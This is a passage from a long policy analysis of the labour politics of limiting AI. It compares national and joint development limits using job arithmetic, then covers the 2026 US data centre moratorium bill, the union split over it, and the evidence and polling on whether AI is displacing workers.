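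A ban on foreign models would leave some of the workers it was meant to protect exposed to foreign competition. A government can forbid a publisher to use a foreign model, but the publisher can send the book to a translation agency abroad that uses one. A domestic translator then loses the work to an import instead of to software used in her own country. To protect her, the government would have to restrict translations from abroad too. The ban would protect a receptionist better, because a hotel can't easily buy her work from another country.

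A country that stops its own AI laboratories can rely on foreign models, but a foreign government can cut off the supply. A manufacturer abroad that had built its design work around the two models Anthropic suspended in the summer would have needed a substitute quickly. If its country had stopped its own laboratories, the only domestic substitute would have been an older model.

### What a development limit leaves in place

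A carbon limit on steel applies to every tonne from existing furnaces, but a limit on AI development does not restrict existing models. Many firms have only just begun to use those models. Most of Anthropic's large customers, for example, reached the $100,000 level within the past year. A company that has just learned to handle customer complaints with today's models could still lay off its complaints staff after a training cap took effect.

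A cap on computing might not even hold capabilities at today's level. Scher and colleagues expect developers to find better algorithms and data before a treaty takes effect. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then be more capable, perhaps by a wide margin, than one trained with the same amount of computing today. This is one reason their treaty would restrict some AI research as well as computing. A law that capped only computing would probably slow job displacement but not stop it.

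A worker who supported a development limit to save her job could therefore still see her employer lay off her colleagues. She might reasonably conclude that the limit had failed, even if it had prevented worse losses. A deployment limit would protect her more immediately, and its results would be easier to see.

### An example with jobs on both sides

Suppose a country has 20,000 jobs in building AI, and new models would displace 50,000 of its workers. If foreign firms had those models and the country's exporters did not, the exporters would lose 30,000 jobs to them. For simplicity, assume also that a development limit eliminates all 20,000 jobs in building AI, and that foreign laboratories finish equivalent models immediately unless the limit also applies to them.

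The table compares three policies with having no limit anywhere. In the first two, the country limits development by itself and either buys foreign models or blocks them. In the third, it joins other countries in a limit that stops anyone from making the new models.

| | Limit alone, buy foreign models | Limit alone, block foreign models | Joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in building AI | −20,000 | −20,000 | −20,000 |
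| Displacement avoided | 0 | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Jobs in exporting firms | 0 | −30,000 | 0 |
| **Net change** | **−20,000** | **0** | **+30,000** |
| New jobs that never appear | 0 | −40,000 | −40,000 |
| **Net change after counting new jobs** | **−20,000** | **−40,000** | **−10,000** |

If a country limits its own AI development but buys foreign models, it loses 20,000 jobs in building AI and saves none, because the same 50,000 workers lose their jobs to foreign software. If it also blocks foreign models, it saves those 50,000 jobs but loses the 20,000 in building AI and another 30,000 in exporting firms, so it has no net gain. Under a joint limit, the exporters' rivals don't have the new models either, so the exporters lose no jobs and the country has 30,000 more jobs than it would with no limit. Existing models displace the same number of workers in every case, so they don't affect the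 comparison.

With AI, coordination turns a loss into a gain, whereas in the steel example it only made the loss smaller. A federation that represented every worker in the country might therefore prefer a joint limit to none.

The last two rows add a complication that doesn't arise with steel. New models might create jobs as well as destroy them, for example if cheaper design work let firms sell many more products. Suppose they create 40,000 jobs in each country that uses them. A country that buys foreign models still gets these jobs, so its result stays at −20,000. The result of blocking foreign models falls from 0 to −40,000, and the result of the joint limit falls from +30,000 to −10,000. All three policies now lose jobs, though the joint limit loses the fewest.

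The same sums work with letters. If B is the number of jobs in building AI, D the number of workers that new models would displace, X the number of jobs that exporters would lose and N the number of new jobs, the results are:

- limit alone and buy foreign models: −B
- limit alone and block foreign models: D − B − X − N
- joint limit: D − B − N

A joint limit therefore always leaves X more jobs than blocking foreign models alone. It leaves more jobs than buying foreign models if D is greater than N, that is, if new models would destroy more jobs than they created. But it leaves more jobs than having no limit only if D is greater than B + N. With the numbers above, the joint limit stops saving jobs once new models would create more than 30,000.

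The 40,000 new jobs may have less political effect than their number suggests. Nobody holds them yet, and a person who would have got one in three years doesn't know it, whereas a translator who expects to lose her job knows what she stands to lose. An economist might go by the bottom row, while an elected politician responds to the net change before new jobs.

The assumption that foreign models arrive immediately also makes a national limit look worse than it is. If they arrive six months late, the country keeps 50,000 people in work for an extra half year, or 25,000 years of work, and loses 20,000 years of work in building AI for each year that the limit lasts. A one-year limit would therefore save 5,000 more years of work than it lost. A limit would have to last more than 15 months to lose more work than it saved, or more than 10 months if the foreign models were four months late and 20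 months if they were eight months late. So a short national limit could protect jobs overall even if a permanent one could not. This advantage disappears if the 40,000 new jobs would in fact be created, because the delay would postpone them too.

### Which differences depend on the limit, and which on forecasts

Whatever kind of limit a government sets, AI laboratories employ few people relative to their revenue, and other firms buy AI as an input. Exporters could therefore suffer from any rule that left them with worse AI than their rivals. A deployment limit might hurt them soonest, because it could take away models they already use.

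Employers can easily import AI models, which undermines limits on development but not limits on deployment. A rule that a manager must review every dismissal applies whether the employer's software comes from California or Beijing, and it also covers existing models. A training cap doesn't stop employers from using imported or existing models, and a data centre moratorium has much the same gaps.

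Apart from the number of jobs in building AI, every factor that determines whether the net change is positive or negative is a forecast. Nobody can count the workers an unbuilt model would displace, the jobs it would create or the orders exporters would lose without it. Estimates of how long foreign models would take to catch up are based on measurements, but those were made while American laboratories were still advancing their own models. Even the claim that many workers would gain from a limit depends on their fears being roughly correct.

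### The case that AI is an ordinary trade-exposed industry

Someone could accept these differences and still class AI with steel as a trade-exposed good. A government deciding whether to act alone cannot choose a joint limit with other countries. If it limits development, customers can turn to foreign laboratories. They may switch faster than steel buyers could, since a foreign laboratory can train a model once and sell it everywhere. Workers who fear displacement gain at most a delay of some months. The leakage rate for a long national limit on AI might be close to 100%, far above the usual estimates for carbon.

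Exporters strengthen this argument, because a limit that successfully kept new models out would spread trade exposure from one industry to every industry that uses them. Koonin expects opposition from oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers as well, and he doubts any administration could resist so many people for long. He also thinks the military value of AI makes countries less willing to accept a limit that their rivals might break.

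The companies make a similar argument about themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. A month later Anthropic announced a six-week delay, which seems to contradict this claim but is much shorter than the four to eight months by which Chinese models trail. The delay is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept one long enough to lose its lead.

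The comparison with steel seems right for a long limit that one country imposes alone. It is weaker for a short one, because foreign laboratories need time to catch up and customers may wait. Koonin's oncologists don't fit the comparison either, since most of them have no foreign competitors. Under a development limit, they would keep their current diagnostic tools but miss out on better ones, whether or not other countries joined. Their complaint resembles that of a household facing a higher electricity bill. It is hard to predict how strongly they would object, because no country has yet asked them to accept such a limit.

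The comparison with steel fails for a joint limit if AI displaces as many people as many workers fear. A global limit on steel emissions still puts some steelworkers out of work, and it gives no other large group of workers a reason to support it to protect their own jobs. A global limit on AI development could keep more people in work than it put out of work. But the people who build AI would lose the same 20,000 jobs under a joint limit as under a national one. Like the Ohio miners, they would have reason to oppose the limit even after every other country had signed it.

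## The workers who would lose from a limit: data centre construction and its unions

The electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople who build data centres are the workers in the AI industry most like steelworkers. Their unions are well organised, and their employers want the same thing from the government as they do. In 2026 they also had a specific bill to oppose.

### The moratorium bill

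Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced it with him and introduced a House version with nine cosponsors in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Both worried about electricity prices and pollution, but they also wanted to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

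The bill covers any facility whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any facility that can draw more than 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes use, and has the equipment AI chips typically need. That equipment must either supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool individual components with liquid. A bank's large data centre could therefore fall under the bill even if nobody had ever trained an AI model there.

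From the day the bill became law, construction and upgrading at these sites could not "commence or proceed", so an electrician halfway through wiring a building would have to stop. But laboratories could still train a larger model by giving it a bigger share of their existing chips.

The halt has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly end it and that also:

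- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release
- make sure workers share in the gains from AI, partly through policies "to prevent job displacement"
- set conditions for later data centres, including local approval, no subsidies, no increase in consumers' electricity bills and union jobs

The union jobs would have to come with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labour agreements. A project labour agreement is a contract, signed before work starts, that sets pay and conditions for everyone on a site.

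The condition on job displacement looks the hardest to meet, because the bill doesn't specify whether wage insurance would be enough or whether employers would have to stop laying people off. The conditions would matter less than they appear to, because a majority in a later Congress that wanted construction to resume could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

The bill promises workers such as translators that data centre construction won't resume until Congress has done something about their jobs. Construction workers such as electricians would lose their work at once. The bill promises them better terms when construction resumes, but no pay in the meantime.

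It would also bar American companies from exporting chips or computers for AI use to any country without comparable laws, so that a company that couldn't build in Ohio couldn't ship the same chips to a site abroad. Few countries have such laws, so chip makers would lose most of their foreign AI sales, and some of their workers' jobs would be at risk too.

The bill had little chance of passing, but it forced unions to take positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* reports that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, some because they feared handing the lead in AI to China.

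### How the unions divided

National Nurses United endorsed the bill. Its co-president Jamie Brown accused hospital executives of using untested AI to replace nurses' judgment and called the growth of data centres a "workers' rights crisis", according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) also endorsed the bill, citing the threat of displacement among other reasons, and rejected what it called a false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight.

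The flight attendants' position is less clear. Their president, Sara Nelson, told Bloomberg Law that "we got to slow down". The union had not formally endorsed the bill by 17 June, but Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* counts the union among the bill's supporters.

Unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants would lose little from a halt to data centre construction, because their members don't do that work. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), with about 900,000 members, has far more to lose. In May it asked all its members to urge Congress to oppose any ban on data centre construction and to support strong labour standards instead. Its legislative director reported in IBEW's *Essential to the Future of AI* (2026) that its principles on data centres had drawn more responses from Congress than anything the union had sent before.

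The plumbers and pipefitters' union targeted individual legislators. When Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, spoke in favour of a national moratorium in June, the union's president, McManus (2026), wrote to him that this was "pandering to extreme activists" and mentioned that the union had more than 1,000 members in his district and 12,000 in his state.

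Neither union opposes all regulation. McManus agreed that AI needs "meaningful guardrails". In January, North America's Building Trades Unions, the umbrella organisation for construction unions, had already endorsed a Senate bill that would set worker protections for data centre construction, calling its standards "common-sense" (NABTU, 2026). In its *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026), the Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council also calls for regulation instead of bans.

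The AFL-CIO has members on both sides. Its president, Liz Shuler, told Semafor's Eleanor Mueller that delegates debated data centres on the floor of its June convention in Minneapolis. In the resolution they adopted, the AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), they demanded that union members build, operate and maintain data centres in the United States and that the owners pay their fair share of energy and water costs. They also asked for protections against AI at work, but not for a moratorium. Shuler answered "No" when Mueller suggested that she would not support one.

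The resolution passed easily, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). That is weak evidence that the unions agree, because it promised something to each side and required no concessions from either. Nelson thought the resolution fell short and wanted all the unions to meet and work out how AI was affecting their industries.

The American Federation of Teachers broke with the AFL-CIO over Kyoto but followed it this time. Its president, Randi Weingarten, stood beside Sanders when he called for the moratorium but then told reporters that her union had not called for one and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO". The professors' association affiliated with her union endorsed the bill anyway.

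Industry money is another possible explanation for the teachers' caution. Truthout reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave $23 million for the union's AI training academy, and some members criticised the arrangement. But the union's deference to the AFL-CIO would explain its position even without the money.

Some public employees have taken a position between the two camps. Delegates to the August convention of AFSCME, the largest public employees' union, submitted a resolution urging affiliates to consider supporting state and local moratoriums while governments study the effects. They wrote mainly about water, electricity costs and lost tax revenue (AFSCME, *Data Centers*, 2026). Public employees have a direct interest in tax revenue because it pays their wages.

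### What the job figures count

The largest figure in the debate, 4.7 million jobs, comes from *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), which the accounting firm PwC prepared for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. PwC estimated that the industry "supported" that many jobs in 2023, but only about 600,000 of them were in the industry itself, where the Census Bureau counted about 500,000 that year. PwC used an economic model to estimate the other 4.1 million, which are jobs at suppliers and at businesses where all these workers spend their wages, such as a restaurant near a data centre.

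A moratorium would eliminate fewer than 4.7 million jobs. Existing data centres would keep running and keep their staff, and many people at the suppliers and restaurants would find other customers. When Sanders introduced his bill, the coalition itself warned that a moratorium would eliminate "hundreds of thousands" of jobs.

Figures for a single building show more clearly who is at risk. Virginia has more data centres than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by its legislature's research staff, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once open, it employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. If a site averages 750 workers over 16 months, construction provides 1,000 person-years of work, as much as the 50 operating staff would do in 20 years.

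Multiplying these figures by the number of sites would overstate total employment. The IBEW says more than 1,600 data centres are under construction. If each had 1,500 workers, they would employ 2.4 million people, over a quarter of all American construction workers. Most of the sites must therefore be smaller than the Virginia example or far from their busiest point.

Spending figures give a more plausible total. Bloomberg Law cites Census figures that put private data centre construction at $50 billion in April 2026, apparently as an annual rate, and at 2.3% of all construction spending. The construction industry employs about 8.3 million people, so if data centres need as many workers per dollar as other construction does, about 190,000 people are building them. The number could be lower, because much of the money goes on equipment. It would be higher if it included the people building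 the power plants and transmission lines that serve the new sites.

About 11% of American construction workers belonged to unions in 2025. At that rate, around 21,000 of these 190,000 workers would be members. The share on data centres is probably much higher, since McManus claims that his members work on more than 90% of them. The AFL-CIO's figure is "tens of thousands" of union members, including those in supply chains. Even 100,000 would be about 3% of the more than 3 million workers the building trades unions represent in the United States and Canada.

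In some places, however, a halt to data centre construction would eliminate a large share of union members' work. Fortune (2026) reports union officials' estimates that data centres provide at least 40% of the building trades' working hours in the Columbus area of Ohio and at least half for the electricians' local around Washington, D.C. Members therefore have a strong reason to attend public meetings, and the companies welcome their help. Bloomberg Law describes unions turning out support at city councils for projects that local residents dislike.

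### How temporary the work is

Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, argued that short-term union construction work isn't worth the loss of many long-term jobs to AI. Don Slaiman, a political coordinator for the electricians' union, disputes that the work is temporary. He told NPR's Andrea Hsu, in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, that the union has contracts extending years ahead and that members will be upgrading the equipment for years after that.

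Slaiman is right that the end of one project doesn't end an electrician's employment. Electricians have always moved from site to site, whether they build hospitals or data centres. Their employment depends on how many sites are under construction at once, and therefore on how fast the industry grows. If companies kept their existing data centres but stopped adding new ones, most of the construction work would disappear, leaving mainly repairs and upgrades. The contracts are good evidence that the work will last for several years, but not that it will last for an electrician's whole career.

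The moratorium bill would be particularly hard on Slaiman's members because it would stop upgrades as well as new buildings, and upgrades are the work he expects to continue after the boom.

### Why the design of the limit matters

Several governments have already adopted moratoriums less severe than the one Sanders proposed. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose one. Her executive order halts new permits until the state has written rules for the largest facilities, as Thibault (2026) reports in *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first*. Workers can generally continue on sites that already have permits. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* likewise says that moratoriums in general won't slow projects already under way.

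An exemption for pending permit applications can decide whether a project survives a moratorium. The law firm Troutman (2026) describes a moratorium in Oldham County, Kentucky, whose first draft exempted developers that had already applied for permits. The county removed the exemption, and a developer that had applied to build a 100-megawatt facility gave up the project there.

The table compares the likely effects of four kinds of limit on construction workers.

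| Limit | Sites under construction | New sites | Upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Halt on new permits | Mostly continue | Stop | Continue if they need no new permit |
| Cap on training computation | Continue unless the owner cancels | Probably fewer | Mostly continue |
| Rule on AI use in hiring or dismissal | Continue | Little change | Continue |

The effect of a training cap is the hardest to predict, because it depends on what companies would do with the data centres. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion went on running models for users and the rest on research and training. The share spent on running models may well have grown since, along with the company's revenue.

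Suppose companies are building 100 data centres, 40 intended for research and training and 60 for running finished models, with 1,000 workers at each. A halt to all construction would eliminate 100,000 jobs. A training cap would eliminate 40,000 if the companies cancelled only the research and training centres. If customers lost interest in AI that had stopped improving, the companies might also cancel half of the other 60, and the loss would rise to 70,000. But if the companies cut prices and sold more of their existing models, they might still need all 100 buildings.

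Long-term contracts would probably soften the loss for a while. If Anthropic, for example, could not get out of its contracts, its suppliers would have reason to finish buildings it no longer needed for training.

Union opposition to construction bans doesn't show that the same unions would fight a training cap. The IBEW's campaign notice and McManus's letter both object to halting construction, and neither mentions limits on training. However, an IBEW strategist said the United States should lead in AI, which suggests some reluctance to hold the laboratories back. The unions might also oppose a cap if a developer told them the cap would mean cancelling their next project. But they would then be defending uncertain future work rather than jobs already scheduled for their members.

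### Why wider coverage doesn't help the builders

State moratoriums push data centre construction to other states. Alan Marzullo, who heads an IBEW local in New York, urged a legislator to oppose a moratorium bill there, arguing that it would send union jobs out of state. The Building Congress, a construction industry group, adds in its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* that workers often follow the jobs. In Seattle, the mayor and council had announced support for a one-year moratorium. MLK Labor, the local labour federation, noted in its *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* (2026) that many tradespeople were already travelling to other states for data centre work.

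A wider limit saves jobs in steel because it removes the competitor's advantage, but it can eliminate jobs for electricians who build data centres. If only New York stops data centre construction, an electrician there can work in Pennsylvania, though he may have to live away from his family. He loses that option if the whole country stops.

Like the Ohio miners, an American electrician would lose his job under either a national or an international limit. If a national limit moved data centre construction to the Persian Gulf, he couldn't easily follow it. Shuler told Mueller that there was "always the threat" of the work moving offshore, so a union leader might still prefer an international limit as fairer.

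### Whether guarantees or other work could change the unions' minds

The Sanders bill promises union jobs on future data centres, but the electricians' union still campaigned against construction bans. One reason is that the bill's jobs would come only after a halt, while developers that want to build can offer union jobs now. In April 2026 the building trades announced the first project labour agreement under their national deal with OpenAI, for a data centre in Michigan, according to NABTU. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that Minnesota and Washington were considering making data centre tax breaks conditional on prevailing wages.

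Guaranteeing the builders' income would address the loss more directly. Paying all 190,000 of them $80,000 each for a year would cost the government about $15 billion, roughly one and a half times OpenAI's revenue for one quarter. A tax on the AI companies could plausibly cover it. Paying only those who failed to find other work would cost less.

Replacing lost wages might not be enough for the unions, however. Employers typically pay into construction workers' pension and health funds for every hour worked, so a long halt would weaken the funds even if every idle member received a cheque. Apprentices also need hours on site to qualify. And the unions would have to trust that the payments would last as long as the halt, which is difficult because Congress has let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse.

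Moving builders to other projects looks more promising, because their skills transfer between industries much more easily than miners' skills do. An electrician who wires data centres can also wire hospitals, factories and power stations. At the same April conference, the building trades announced an agreement for a nuclear energy project in Tennessee, and the AFL-CIO wants a larger electricity grid. A government could pair a moratorium with a commitment to start enough of this work in the same places.

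How much such a commitment would need to provide depends on whether construction is short of skilled workers. Some executives say it is, because of data centres, new factories and energy projects. If they are right, many idle electricians could find work quickly without government help. NABTU's *The U.S. Does Not Have a Skilled Craft Labor Shortage* (2026) denies that there is a shortage and blames employers for failing to plan. If the unions are right, a sudden halt would leave more of their members out of work. Unions have an interest in denying a shortage because doing so weakens the case for training workers outside the union system, and employers have an interest in claiming one.

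The unions have also recently seen public promises fail. NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, complained in *Blue-Collar Construction Workers and Their Families Need Your Help, Mr. President* (July 2025) that people around President Trump were cancelling projects and with them thousands of construction jobs. A union that had seen this would probably want signed contracts for replacement work before it gave up a data centre. Some of that work could also disappear under a limit, because part of the demand for new power plants comes from data centres.

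A halt in three years' time could put more union members out of work than a halt today. Fortune reports that some unions are doubling their apprentice classes and expanding their training centres because they expect more data centre work, and those apprentices will need jobs when they finish.

Some writers on the left think the building trades could be won over. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that the trades could ally with opponents of data centres and use their position to demand job protection and a share of the profits. In November the labour organiser Stephen Lerner called on unions to join the opposition outright, in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

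Jacobin's proposal seems more realistic, because public opposition gives the unions more bargaining power with the companies. A developer facing an angry council will pay more for the electricians' support than one whose permit is certain. But this also gives the unions a reason to want the threat of a moratorium to continue, though not a moratorium itself. Building trades unions and businesses have already formed a coalition to press for "common-sense" regulation, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*. To draw the unions out of that coalition, supporters of a halt would need to offer work that starts when the data centre work stops, in Columbus as well as in Tennessee.

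## The workers who fear AI, and what they ask governments for

Most Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, even though a translator who has less work than last year can't be sure that AI is the reason, and economists can't yet tell her. The work that a moratorium would stop is easier to identify, because an electrician can name the data centre where it would have been done. So far, unions and legislators have mostly proposed rules for employers and money for people who lose their jobs, and few have asked for limits on training more capable models.

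### Whether AI is displacing workers

The most discussed evidence concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (revised August 2026), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They compared 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment in the exposed group was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other group. The gap reported in the November 2025 version was 16%.

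According to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień* (2026), the number of young people in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% from November 2022 to June 2026, while the number in the less exposed ones rose by about 10%. If each group had started with 100 people, they would now number 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the 19% gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Employers also opened the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, so the figure does not mean that one in five lost their job. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economists found no widespread displacement across the economy.

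They don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it emerged before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it persists when they exclude technology companies and account for interest rates and remote work. It is also largest in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were partly responsible.

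In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu looked for the same damage in unemployment and didn't find it. They used the government's monthly household survey to follow 22-to-25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of earlier years. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either. A household survey reaches relatively few recent graduates, so they could have missed a small increase.

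Both results could be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and sells houses instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation but doesn't count as unemployed. According to newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*, 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, while 42% had jobs that didn't require a degree. The 42% is weak evidence that AI is to blame, because the share was already around 40% long before ChatGPT.

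European researchers disagree in much the same way. The ifo Institute in Munich reported on 9 November that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. Eurofound, an agency of the European Union, had concluded in September that evidence from the 27 member countries did not confirm that the young were disproportionately affected. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) compares the two findings. In Eurofound's data, the rate at which young people started new jobs fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly larger drop in proportion. Eurofound studied a wider age range, 15 to 29, and classified occupations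 by how much people actually use AI, while ifo classified them by how much of the work AI could do. The ifo researchers warn that Germany's changing population and longer periods of training may explain part of their result.

Other American evidence from the autumn is mixed. On 14 October, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 people who had lost a job, as UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports. Because they couldn't ask whether AI was the cause, they ranked people by the exposure of their occupation, their industry's use of AI and whether the employer had eliminated the position, and treated the top 30% as probable victims of AI. Those who lost such jobs from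 2025 onwards took about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find new work. Before 2023 there was no significant difference between the two groups, which suggests something changed when AI spread, though not necessarily because of it.

### What employers and workers blame on AI

The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times as many as in October (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The employers that blamed AI now included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

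One month of announcements is a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Employers blamed AI for 21% of the cuts they announced from January to November, but total announced cuts in those months were 41% lower than a year earlier. By October, economic conditions had overtaken AI as the leading reason given in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026). Some announcements also cover several years. Procter & Gamble plans to cut its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. Executives may prefer to tell investors that job cuts are due to automation rather than weak sales.

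Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov survey 1,250 American workers between 30 July and 4 August 2026. He asked, "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI," with the automation of previous tasks as an example, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 3% said yes and about 95% no, while about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI. Dixon's study is unfinished and has not been peer-reviewed.

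Three percent of the more than 150 million employed people in the United States is about 4.5 million, or roughly 20 times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. The employers' number is too low because they don't announce every dismissal. The survey's number may be too high, because 3% of the sample is only about 38 people and some of them may have guessed at the cause. The survey question would also miss graduates whom nobody hired, the group that worries the Stanford economists, because they haven't lost a job.

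The economy as a whole shows little sign of a wave of layoffs. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although 28% of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to Infokava's *Ринок праці США несподівано просів* (2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs considers the wave delayed and expects employers to keep hiring and dismissing few people for another year. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects may be appearing in slower hiring instead of rising unemployment. This seems the most likely reading of the evidence, at least for young people in exposed occupations.

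Slower hiring could still have several causes. In a New York Times article carried in 聯合新聞網's *紐時賞析／AI搶工作？*, Ben Casselman mentions high interest rates and changes in demand after the pandemic. He also describes three ways AI could reduce hiring. Companies may be replacing workers with it, saving on staff to pay for it, or waiting to learn where it will be useful, in which case they may start hiring again next year.

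### What people tell pollsters

Many more people fear AI than have lost jobs to it. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, rather than too slowly or at about the right pace. That share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called protecting American workers an "extremely" or "very" important government priority for AI, with little difference between the parties.

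Many people hold only one of these opinions. If 80% want workers protected and 64% think development is too fast, at least 16% of adults want protection but don't think development is too fast. About half of adults also gave high priority to promoting innovation, so at least 30% must want both innovation and protection for workers. A politician could offer those people better unemployment benefits or a rule against automated dismissals, but they might not welcome a cap on training. Saying that AI is moving too fast also leaves open who should slow it down and what the respondent would give up for that.

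People also worry about AI for reasons other than jobs. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% of respondents to an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos saw a high risk that the growth of AI would eliminate many jobs. Majorities in every party, age group and income group shared this view. More respondents, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. While 57% called AI bad for society, 50% said it was good for them personally. Some people who expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs may therefore have little reason to campaign to protect their own.

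Young people are more worried. The Pew Research Center found that 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up 12 percentage points from two years earlier, newmoney reports. The Stanford results also concern this age group most directly.

Workers surveyed by unions almost unanimously support specific rules for employers. The AFL-CIO surveyed more than 1,200 workers and found that 95% wanted a human to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). The AFL-CIO has an interest in that answer, and it asked the question without mentioning any drawbacks. But even a badly worded question would rarely get 95% agreement if many workers disagreed.

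### Whether the threat of automation changes policy preferences

Baobao Zhang ran three experiments with American workers for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) to test whether the fear of losing work makes people want different policies, which polls can't show. She gave information about automation to a random half of the respondents in each experiment and compared the two halves. The information convinced workers that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change what they wanted from the government on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang did not test limits on the technology itself, so some of the workers she alarmed may have wanted those.

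*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), by Aina Gallego, Alexander Kuo and colleagues, reports a Spanish survey in which most workers thought new technology at work was good for them. The worried minority were not clearly more likely than others to want compensation, but they preferred policies that would slow technological change. In other surveys, reviewed by Chueri and Törnberg in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), workers at risk from automation tended to support compensation, though not necessarily spending on skills.

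The disagreement may come partly from the questionnaires, since respondents could choose a slowdown only if it was listed. Both Zhang and Gallego's group also collected their data before ChatGPT, when "automation" mostly meant robots and software for routine work. Spanish respondents who wanted technology to slow down were probably thinking of their own workplaces rather than AI laboratories, so their answers show support for deployment limits more clearly than for a training cap.

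### What politicians propose in 33 parliaments

Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg examined what politicians propose when they talk about AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany, India and Japan. They narrowed these to 19,411 by searching in many languages for terms connected with AI and automation. They then ran each remaining speech, in its original language, through Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, an AI model, which classified 5,317 as linking AI to work.

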